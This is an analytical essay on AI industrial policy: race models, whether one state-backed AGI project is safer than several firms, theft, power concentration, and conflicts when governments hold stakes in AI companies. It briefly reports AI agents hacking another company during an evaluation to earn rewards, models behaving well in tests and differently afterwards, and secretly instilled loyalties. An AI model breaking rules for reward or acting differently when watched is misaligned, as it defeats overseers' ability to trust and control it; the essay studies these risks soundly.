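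Government testing has already led to some changes. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with other techniques to take over the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. However, OpenAI had invited the testers and had its own reasons to want a secure product. Officials can therefore find problems that a developer missed, but this case is not evidence that a developer would accept a fix that cost it months of sales.

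A government that gives out free compute could run a better test. Start-ups that narrowly win an award should be much like those that narrowly miss one. If only the winners have to test their models, officials can compare how often each group delays or changes a release over the next two years. With only a few dozen companies, the result would be rough, and the extra compute could also affect the winners' behaviour. Exempting some winners from the testing requirement would separate its effect from that of the compute.

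The Pentagon dispute is unusually well documented because the lawsuit made dated emails and draft contract terms public. These show which restrictions Anthropic had before the government's demand, which it gave up, and which it kept despite the threats. No comparable public record exists for safety conditions attached to the money or compute that governments give national champions. Governments could create one by publishing each condition when they award the support, then publishing the test results and any changes the company made before release.

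## Is AI development safer with one state-backed project or several competing companies?

A company can agree to every safety test a government asks for and still hurry through them because a competitor is about to release a better model. The main safety argument for a national champion is that this pressure would ease if the government backed one developer so heavily that the others gave up. Formal models of AI races support this argument under some conditions, but they leave out foreign governments, theft and what the winner would do with its power.

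Most of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that could do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence would be far more capable than that.

### How competition can reduce safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

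score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the safety level the team chose, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

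Suppose that e and µ are both 1, and that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. In return it accepts an extra risk ε of causing a disaster. That risk matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n when there are n teams. The teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the cost:

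ε × s × e/µ = ε/n, which gives s = µ/(e × n)

Two teams therefore each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 1/5, and the risk is 80%. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it worries less about the harm its own AI would do. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety because it has nobody to overtake.

Lower enmity also reduces the risk of disaster. If e falls to 0.5, two competing teams choose complete safety, and the risk with five teams falls to 60%. The table gives the risk at this level of enmity. A high µ means that capability usually decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

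| Whose capability each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Five teams are usually more dangerous than two, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, only a weak team takes large risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

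Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If they know their own, learning about their rivals' capability can reduce the risk when µ is low, because a leader that sees it is well ahead can take more care. When µ is high, it increases the risk, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its safety, and with five teams there is often a close rival.

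AI companies publish their models' test scores, so the last row is probably closest to the real race. However, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in which revealing capabilities reduces the risk unless the race is highly competitive and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The 2013 result is therefore a weak argument for secrecy.

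The percentages only illustrate how the model works, since nobody can measure enmity or µ. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but real developers can also do harm during the race. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the incident as evidence that AI systems already break rules to earn rewards.

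### Cheap compute for one developer

Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge. A government with a champion more often gives one developer cheaper inputs, and Jensen and colleagues modelled the effect of this on safety. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (x) and safety (y):

p = B × xᵝ

s = A × yᵅ / pᶿ

Here p is the system's performance. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with more compute. The most important term is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. A high θ means a large "safety tax".

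A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Its safety, s, is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. In the main version of the model, every developer can cause a disaster. If two developers both have s = 4, the chance that neither causes one is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

Cheaper compute for everyone can make this race more dangerous. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2. If a developer doubles its spending on both performance and safety, its odds of avoiding disaster fall by 29%, because the better performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling improves the odds by 19%. In general, when identical developers all get cheaper compute, safety falls if θ is greater than α/β.

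By contrast, a large enough subsidy for one developer reduces the risk of disaster almost to zero, because the other developers can no longer compete and the champion can spend its subsidized compute on safety. This is the formal safety case for a champion. But a smaller subsidy can increase the risk, because the champion's rivals can still compete.

A government with a limited budget has to decide which developers to help. If the safety tax is fairly high, helping the more productive developer is safer than helping the weaker one, because a bigger lead relieves the pressure on the developer most likely to win. If the tax is low and every developer can cause a disaster, it can be safer to help the weaker one, which might otherwise cut corners to keep up. If the tax is very high, the safest choice may be to subsidise nobody.

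Backing the more cautious company works only in some cases. Jensen and colleagues define a cautious developer as one that thinks safety is hard to achieve. Subsidizing it is the better choice if its rival is far more complacent and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the two differ only somewhat, the subsidy can do harm.

A cautious developer can also be defined as one that expects a disaster to do more harm. Under this definition, subsidising the reckless developer is safer in many cases, because a reckless developer that falls behind cuts its safety work sharply, while a cautious one keeps more of it.

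These results give little support to programmes like Britain's Sovereign AI fund. Its investments are too small to drive out the leading companies, and subsidies of that size may help or harm. Only the United States, and perhaps China, could favour one developer on the scale the model requires.

### If another government responds

In the model, a single outside body sets the price of compute for each developer, and no other government offers its own champion a discount. If Washington subsidises an American champion and Beijing matches the subsidy, both developers get cheaper compute. The subsidies cancel out commercially, as with Boeing and Airbus, but they can also increase the risk of a disaster. If the two developers are otherwise alike, cheaper compute lowers safety whenever θ is above α/β.

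Even without a foreign response, the champion might not use its cheap compute for safety. In the model, the value of winning is fixed, so a developer that is securely ahead gains nothing from better performance. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their result weakens if developers value performance for its own sake. A government that wants better weapons or more exports will value performance, and may press its champion to continue at full speed. Giving the champion cheap compute only in return for a fixed level of safety would deal with this better, and Jensen and colleagues suggest studying such contracts.

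The model also doesn't allow companies to enter or leave the race. Its results come from solving many numerical cases, not from mathematical proofs, so they could not hold for untested values.

### The proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence."

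In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tentatively preferred several regulated projects to a single combined Western one. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman opposed any race to superintelligence and wanted the United States and China to agree not to build it, with checks on whether each was complying.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence. A state that tries to dominate others through AI would have to expect them to sabotage its project. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Others want a multinational laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

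| Proposal | Race at home | Race abroad | Theft | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American government project | Ends if the companies join | America gains a lead and spends part of it on safety | Military security | American checks and balances |
| Several regulated companies | Continues under regulation | Less reason for China to speed up | Government provides or requires security | Several independent companies |
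| Agreement not to build superintelligence | No race to superintelligence | Each side checks the other | No superintelligence to steal | Nobody controls a superintelligence |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Companies still compete | Fear of sabotage discourages a bid for dominance | Protection for chips and models | No state gains a monopoly |
| Allied partnership | Falls as companies join | A large lead and clearer signals to China | Weaker than one state, stronger than companies | Allies are consulted, but Washington decides |
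| Multinational laboratory | Ends only if it replaces the companies | Ends only if China joins | Many governments to secure | Members share control |

### Would a single project end the race at home?

A single project would have no domestic competitor to beat, but Davidson and Hadshar think the safety benefit might be modest. Teams inside the project could still race one another, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and can win customers by offering a safer product.

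However, customers can only reward safety they can see. A business will notice if an AI agent deletes its files, but it probably won't notice if a model behaves well in tests and differently afterwards. A large customer may even prefer fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Anthropic with other suppliers.

Having more developers also creates more chances of a serious mistake. If each of five developers had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23%. A single project with the same 5% risk would be much safer than the five together, but a careless one with a 25% risk would be slightly worse. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect how well projects are run to matter more than how many there are.

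They also expect that bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow a single project down. That is a disadvantage if the aim is to beat China, but if the aim is to gain time for safety research, it may be the best reason to have a single project.

### Racing with China

Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead would be good for safety, because the United States could give up part of it to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Davidson and Hadshar accept this reasoning and note that pooling the West's compute might increase the lead. But China might pool its own compute in response, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan. It would also be politically harder to pause a project created to beat China, even if it was well ahead.

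Katzke and Futerman argue that if America's lead were large enough to let it slow down for safety, that lead could start a war. They accept, for the sake of argument, Aschenbrenner's assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. On that assumption, China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the project succeeded. China might hold back if it expected to win the race itself, but then America's lead would be too small to let it slow down.

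If an AI could defeat any army, losing control of it would be more dangerous, because it would threaten even the country that built it. Such a military lead also suggests very rapid progress, since a slow advance would give other states time to catch up. Researchers would then have little time to develop ways of controlling each new system.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

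If China holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q to the United States and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better if q is more than one in nine, so the United States would need only slight trust in China. But if winning alone were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever China did. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore largely about how good a victory would be for the winner. Katzke and Futerman think a winner would face war, lose control of its AI or see its democracy destroyed.

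Rendall and colleagues concede that a government may reasonably race if it expects its rival to do so. Suppose the US government believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if America does not. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, which Armstrong and colleagues would call an enmity of 1, it will build the superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials in this position would accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

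Deterrence by sabotage is meant to prevent that choice, but it might not work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could reliably stop a project. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over work that appeared harmless. In a 2025 reply that they cite, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that mutual sabotage would probably fail.

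More recent writers have mostly argued against racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warned that a race would leave less time and money for safety and make public debate harder by encouraging secrecy. Miles Brundage and Grace Werner argued in 2025 that China will have powerful AI whatever the United States does, and Brundage concluded in *New Article with Grace Werner* that the United States needs to cooperate with China on safety even while competing with it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argued that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

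Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, since it has allowed NVIDIA to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If China is not racing, a large American government project might start the race that its supporters believe is already under way.

An agreement would still have to be verifiable. Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This seems optimistic, because companies train their commercial models in the same kind of data centre and on the same kind of chips that a superintelligence project would use. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement might therefore give researchers several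 more years to work on safety but not prevent superintelligence permanently.

### Keeping the models from thieves

A lead in AI is worth little if a rival can steal it. In 2024 Aschenbrenner warned that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months (reproduced in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024).

RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for AI developers. Level three would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while levels four and five are meant to defend against attacks by hostile states. According to Belfield, no company had reached level three in 2024.

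A government project could have stronger security, but this could slow it down by driving away the people it needs. Belfield describes government sites where staff work in cramped, windowless rooms without their own phones, and where security officers ask about their finances and private lives. Foreign citizens often cannot work there. Many AI researchers would probably refuse such conditions.

Merging the companies would leave thieves with fewer systems to attack. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that a single project would be a more valuable target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. A very large project could also have more employees and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. Soviet spies still stole key information from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in extreme secrecy.

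Katzke and Futerman argue that China will keep pace if it can steal American work, but that successfully keeping the work secret creates a different danger because it gives China more reason to attack.

The need for better security is a good argument for government help but a weak one for a single project, because the government could require every frontier developer to reach a given level of security and help them all do so. One site might still be easier to defend than five, and Davidson and Hadshar accept that this could make their preference for several projects wrong.

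### Who would control the winner?

Whoever controlled the only superintelligence might be able to overpower everyone else, including the government that paid for it. A British or French champion some way behind the frontier would not have this power, so this objection to a single project applies mainly to an American or Chinese project, or to an international one that reached superintelligence first.

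Aschenbrenner trusted the American constitution to prevent abuse, writing that its checks and balances "have held for over 200 years" (quoted in Dubach, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). But those checks depend partly on people refusing to carry out illegal orders. A president who wanted to stay in office after losing an election would need help from soldiers and officials. Katzke and Futerman warn that a few people in control of a superintelligence could do without that help, so a coup would be much more likely to succeed. They suggest that the AI would have to refuse orders that broke the constitution.

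Davidson and Hadshar worry that someone could secretly train an AI to be loyal to that person. If several companies had similar skills, one of them might discover such a loyalty in another's model. A single project would have fewer outside experts able to check its work, and it would be closer to the government supposed to supervise it. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the public might have only much weaker AI.

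Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI effectively becomes a world government. *AI centralization and the One Ring* also warns about the power of a single project, but acknowledges that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to maintain.

Having several companies doesn't guarantee that power will remain divided. One company might automate its own research and pull far ahead of the others. Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring the leader to sell its competitors models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. This would limit its lead, but it would also put powerful models in more hands and give thieves more copies to steal.

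If governments do create a single project, Davidson and Hadshar would limit it to training and safety-testing the most advanced models, while private companies adapted slightly less advanced ones and competed to sell them. They would also bar the project from paying for political lobbying or investing in the media. But they have not seen a plan that would reliably hold once the project became powerful, since a government that writes such rules can also change them.

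They conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control is below 10%. Someone who thought the chance was much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for fewer dangerous projects.

### Sharing a project with allies or rivals

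Belfield proposes limiting the power of any one government by involving several. He would follow the example of the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with private companies and allied countries. Allies that paid more towards the aircraft got better access to it and to the contracts. In an AI partnership, Britain and Canada could contribute researchers, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could help supply chips. The partners would begin with one pilot model and invest more only if it succeeded.

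Allies in a joint project would want to see evidence before paying, so one leader would find it harder to begin a secret training run, and China might have less reason to fear a surprise attack. Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project came first on five, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. The F-35, a fighter jet programme funded by several allies, is notorious for delays and rising costs.

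The allies would have less influence than the word "partnership" suggests. Belfield expects the American government to make the final decisions, so an ally that disagreed could do little except leave. During the Second World War, Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but afterwards the United States refused to share the bomb with them.

The financial argument for sharing has also weakened. In 2024 Belfield expected the data centre for a leading model in 2030 to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, enough that a company would be staking its future on it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are already investing on that scale. They may not sustain this, but for now they don't need governments to pay for their computers.

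CERN is a more equal model, because its members pool money to build machines that no small country could afford alone. Under a 2023 proposal, a Multinational AGI Consortium would develop the most advanced AI as a single international project. Belfield objects that CERN's physics has little military use, whereas advanced AI has a great deal, and he considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. But a project without China would not end the international race, and might make it worse if Beijing saw the rest of the world combining against it.

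Forethought has since explored other designs. *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty and tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable. In a Forethought podcast, Hadshar discusses a model based on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium founded in 1964. It would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure, and countries would join a coalition led by the United States. This might attract governments that want access to AGI more than a role in research, but members would still have to agree how to divide the votes.

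Rendall and colleagues point out that plans for shared control of AI face some of the same obstacles as the failed 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy. They think joint safety research could succeed even if larger agreements fail. If American and Chinese researchers found a reliable way to control advanced AI and shared it, whichever country built superintelligence first would be more likely to do so safely. Neither government would have to merge its companies or give up its champions to take part.

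## Can a government regulate a company it owns or promotes?

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it makes a rule that lowers the company's value. A government that only promotes the company as a national champion risks embarrassment if the company's model turns out to be dangerous. Officials in either position can still regulate the company, but they have a reason to delay rules or enforce them gently. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a lenient decision is sensible or favors the company.

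The conflict can also make a government too harsh. A government that wants shares in a company can threaten it with rules until the company hands them over.

### What the US government owns

Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that for decades Washington supported industry with grants and tax incentives and generally avoided owning shares. The second Trump administration changed this quickly. By December 2026 the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counted stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. An earlier tally, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, lists thirty deals worth $26.7 billion.

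The largest holding is in Intel, the chipmaker. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows that $5.7 billion of this came from the company's existing CHIPS Act grant agreement and $3.2 billion from an existing military chip programme. By July 2026 the shares were worth $42 billion (Roytburg, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, 2026).

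The department also released Intel from its obligations under the grant agreement, as far as the law allowed. According to Roytburg, the terms it dropped included the right to reclaim grant money and a share of profits. The government therefore gave up enforceable conditions in return for shares it must usually vote as Intel's board recommends.

The deal contains one strong condition. If Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip-manufacturing business within five years, the government may buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At July's price of about $97, those shares would have been worth $18 billion more than the government would have paid, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. This gives Intel a good reason to keep its factories, and the government can enforce the condition without a vote.

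The government could take a stake in NVIDIA next. In a November 2026 interview, President Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of the company. Senior officials told Semafor to take the remark seriously, although nobody had yet raised the idea with NVIDIA (Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says*). NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer that lawmakers were investigating over chips that may have reached China. The board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump intervened. In the interview about the stake, Trump also called a pardon for Huang "always an option", though he didn't expect to need it (Fakti's *Trump Considers Government Stake in Nvidia and Pardon for Huang*). Prosecutors have not publicly charged Huang with anything.

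Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that each leading American developer give 5% of its shares to a public fund. The fund would resemble the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a dividend. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reports that the plan might need an act of Congress and that other developers might refuse. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take 50%, and Trump has said the two "aren't that far apart" on the economics (Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

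According to The Irish Times, OpenAI hoped that giving the administration a financial interest would remove political obstacles. This is some evidence that the conflict of interest is real, because the company apparently expected the government to regulate it more favorably as an owner.

### What a rule would cost the state

At a valuation of $852 billion, a government that owned 5% of OpenAI would hold a stake worth $42.6 billion. If it required six months of safety tests before each release, and investors responded by cutting the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $4.26 billion on paper.

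That is about 0.06% of what the federal government spends in a year. If the tests had even a small chance of preventing a disaster, the country as a whole would be better off. But the officials who manage the stake would have to explain the loss, and they would get no credit for a disaster that didn't happen.

The sums would be larger for NVIDIA. The scandal over Huang and smuggled chips wiped out $1.5 trillion of the company's value, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. A government with a 9.9% stake would have lost about $150 billion. The Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls, would have had to investigate smuggling while each new finding reduced the value of the government's shares.

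Defenders of public stakes can reply that the US government already has a financial interest in every profitable company, because it taxes profits at 21%. A company's value V is roughly what investors would pay today for its future profits after tax. If t is the tax rate, the tax on those profits is worth:

T = V × t / (1 − t)

At a 21% corporation tax rate, the future tax a company will pay is worth about 27% of the company's value. For OpenAI that is $226 billion, more than five times the value of a 5% stake. A rule that cut OpenAI's profits by a tenth would cost the Treasury about $22.6 billion in future tax, and owning the stake would add only $4.26 billion to that loss. The tax figure is probably lower in practice, since developers can set early losses against later profits. Still, governments already regulate companies whose profits they tax, so a financial interest alone does not stop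 them from regulating.

But tax gives a government an interest in companies generally, while shares give it an interest in particular ones. If the new rule moved a tenth of OpenAI's value to Google because Google already runs the required tests, tax revenue would hardly change, but a government with shares only in OpenAI would lose $4.26 billion. Altman's plan would avoid this bias because the public would own 5% of both companies. It would still give the government a reason to protect the large developers from a start-up in which it had no shares.

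Shares also have a public price. Nobody knows how much tax OpenAI will pay in 2035, but Trump could boast in June 2026 that Intel's shares had risen more than sixfold. That gain does not appear in any budget document. Roytburg cites William Henagan's finding that federal budget rules count a purchase of shares as spending and provide little means of recording the returns. Officials therefore face more political than fiscal pressure to protect a stake.

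### Have the stakes affected policy?

Sandler writes in *State Capitalism in America* that the departments buying stakes promised to "use state power to increase the value of their investments". Intel's board had reason to expect such help. In *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, Primack (2026) describes board papers revealed by a shareholder lawsuit. A Commerce Department lawyer had told Intel's finance chief not to think of the proposed stake as a negotiation. In the papers, board members were warned that refusing would have consequences and asked to consider what a friendly administration could do for Intel, "including with customers".

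*The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome, 2026) reports that Apple's chief executive asked for an exemption from tariffs in August 2025, the month the government took its stake in Intel. Trump and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly pressed him to have Intel make Apple's chips. Apple got the exemption, and ten months later Trump announced a deal between the two companies. Lincicome, who works for Cato and opposes such stakes, doesn't prove that the exemption led to the deal. If it did, the government used a tariff to find business for a company it partly owned, and Intel's competitors had no such help.

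The Commerce Department has the clearest conflict of interest in AI. It owns the Intel shares, runs the export programme and the export controls, and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government. In June 2026 Trump put Lutnick in charge of export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reports that Lutnick had also discussed putting shares in AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund. Nothing published shows that he linked the two, but an executive in Anthropic's position would have to wonder whether offering the government shares might loosen the controls.

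A government can have a financial interest in a decision even when it owns no shares in the company affected. Under a licensing rule of January 2026, the US government receives part of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China. Mint puts the government's portion at 15–20%, so sales of $10 billion would bring in at least $1.5 billion. The Treasury therefore loses revenue immediately whenever officials refuse a licence on security grounds.

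At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang accepted that smugglers had taken NVIDIA's chips to China, but blamed companies far down the supply chain. The federal government had no stake in NVIDIA, so ownership can't explain any leniency towards the company. If officials were lenient, a likelier reason is NVIDIA's importance to the stock market and to American leadership in AI. Selling every government stake would not remove that kind of pressure.

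### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission is the standard example of an agency that both promoted and regulated an industry. A 1954 law required it to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. In the mid-1960s its experts estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 45,000 people, but the commission did not release the work until 1973. At 1972 hearings on emergency cooling systems, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety criteria.

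Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The Senate committee that examined the bill presented it as a response to growing criticism that the commission had a basic conflict between regulating nuclear power and promoting it. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate agency took over research and promotion.

Separating the two jobs removed the official conflict, but many of the regulators moved to the new agency and did not immediately change their habits. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced how they worked.

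### BaFin and Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company that many Germans saw as their country's answer to Silicon Valley. In 2018 it was briefly worth more than Deutsche Bank. The Financial Times began publishing evidence of false accounting at Wirecard's Asian offices in January 2019. The next month BaFin, the German financial regulator, banned investors from placing new bets against the company's shares for two months. It then filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. In September Chancellor Angela Merkel promoted Wirecard on a visit to China. The company collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist.

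The European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed the Wirecard case in 2020 and found failings in how German authorities had examined the company's accounts. It also saw a risk that the finance ministry could influence BaFin, the financial regulator, because BaFin reported to the ministry so often and in such detail, sometimes before acting. A German parliamentary inquiry strongly criticised BaFin in 2021, and the regulator's president lost his job.

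BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, assumed that Wirecard was the victim and its critics were the threat, even though the state owned no stake in the company. National pride is only part of the explanation. Munich prosecutors had passed BaFin a claim that speculators were plotting against Wirecard. BaFin also treated Wirecard as a technology firm and directly supervised only its banking subsidiary. A government that has put its hopes in one AI developer could easily make the same mistake when a researcher reports that the developer's model is unsafe.

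### Boeing's safety checks

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a legal duty to promote aviation until 1996. It has also long relied on manufacturers to do much of its checking, because it can't employ enough engineers to examine every part of an aircraft. For example, Boeing employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether a Boeing design meets the rules.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient, and that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own engineers. The committee also published a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% of those who replied reported possible undue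 pressure.

However, an expert committee that advised the transport secretary defended delegation, and did not think the aircraft would necessarily have been safer if the FAA had done all the work itself. Congress kept the system but let the FAA approve the individual employees, and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. An AI regulator would probably need similar rules, since most of the people who understand a new model work for the company that made it.

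Neither Wirecard nor Boeing was state-owned, so these cases are better evidence about promotion and dependence than about ownership. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro studied ownership directly in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), using American power plants, hospitals and water utilities. Publicly owned facilities broke environmental laws more often than private ones, and regulators were less likely to punish them for it. But local governments owned many of these facilities outright, so the study is weaker evidence about a small holding such as a 5% stake in OpenAI.

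### What could the public gain from a stake?

A stake can give the public a share of the company's gains, inside information and a vote. Non-voting shares normally provide only the first.

| Type of holding | Share of gains | Inside information | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares with a board seat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The government's Intel shares | Yes | No | With the board, apart from limited exceptions |
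| Non-voting shares | Yes | Only if a contract adds it | No |
| "Golden share", as in U.S. Steel | Little or none | Depends on the contract | A veto over some decisions |

The gains would be modest now. A $42.6 billion stake is worth about $125 per American, and a fund that paid out 4% a year would give each person $5 annually. Supporters are thinking of a future in which AI companies earn much of what workers earn now. If OpenAI's value rose twentyfold, the payment would be $100 a year, and stakes in other developers would add to it.

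It's unclear when the money would arrive. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor that he expects no normal dividends from AI companies for a very long time, so the fund would have to sell shares. The government could raise about as much in the long run by increasing the tax on these companies' profits from 21% to about 25%, because 5% of after-tax profits is roughly 4% of pre-tax profits. A tax wouldn't give the government a reason to favour one company over another. But Congress might not pass it, and companies can move profits abroad more easily than they can take back shares.

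The information useful to a regulator is test results and accident reports, which shareholders don't normally receive. A director appointed by the government might see them, but directors have to act in the company's interest and keep its secrets. A law could require every developer to provide the same documents.

The veto attached to a golden share is stronger than a 5% vote, but a government can use it to protect production. Lincicome describes how the administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel and stopped the company from ending production at an old plant in Illinois. A government with a veto over an AI company might similarly use it to keep a data centre in a marginal constituency.

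Supporters of public ownership also criticize the government's stake in Intel. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* describes the arrangement as "capital without control, ownership without governance". This may be the worst combination for a regulator, because passive shares give the government a financial reason to go easy on the company but almost no means of making it more careful.

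### Reducing the conflict

The most direct remedy is to separate the regulator from the owner. Congress could move AI testing and export licensing out of the Commerce Department, or leave them there and give the shares to someone else. Moving the shares would be quicker and keep the department's experts together. Kemeny's findings suggest that a new regulator also needs some new people, and the Wirecard case shows that even a separate agency needs protection from the ministry above it.

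An arm's-length fund could hold the shares under managers who take no instructions from ministers. This works better if the fund also sells most of its AI shares and buys a broad mix of companies. If the $42.6 billion were in a fund with 1% of its value in OpenAI, a 10% fall in OpenAI's price would cost the public about $43 million instead of $4.26 billion. The public wealth fund that OpenAI proposed "could invest in diversified, long-term assets" (Thubron, 2026, in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). By diversifying, the public would give up some of the gains if AI companies later did much better than the rest of the market.

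If the government keeps the shares, it can at least limit them. RealClearMarkets' *When the Government Dabbles, Freedom Wobbles* (2025) recommends the smallest stake that achieves its purpose, no control rights and a firm exit. An exit date matters because a struggling company may need more money, and an owner finds it hard to refuse. But a sale can itself create a conflict of interest, since officials planning one have a reason to postpone an unwelcome rule until the sale is complete.

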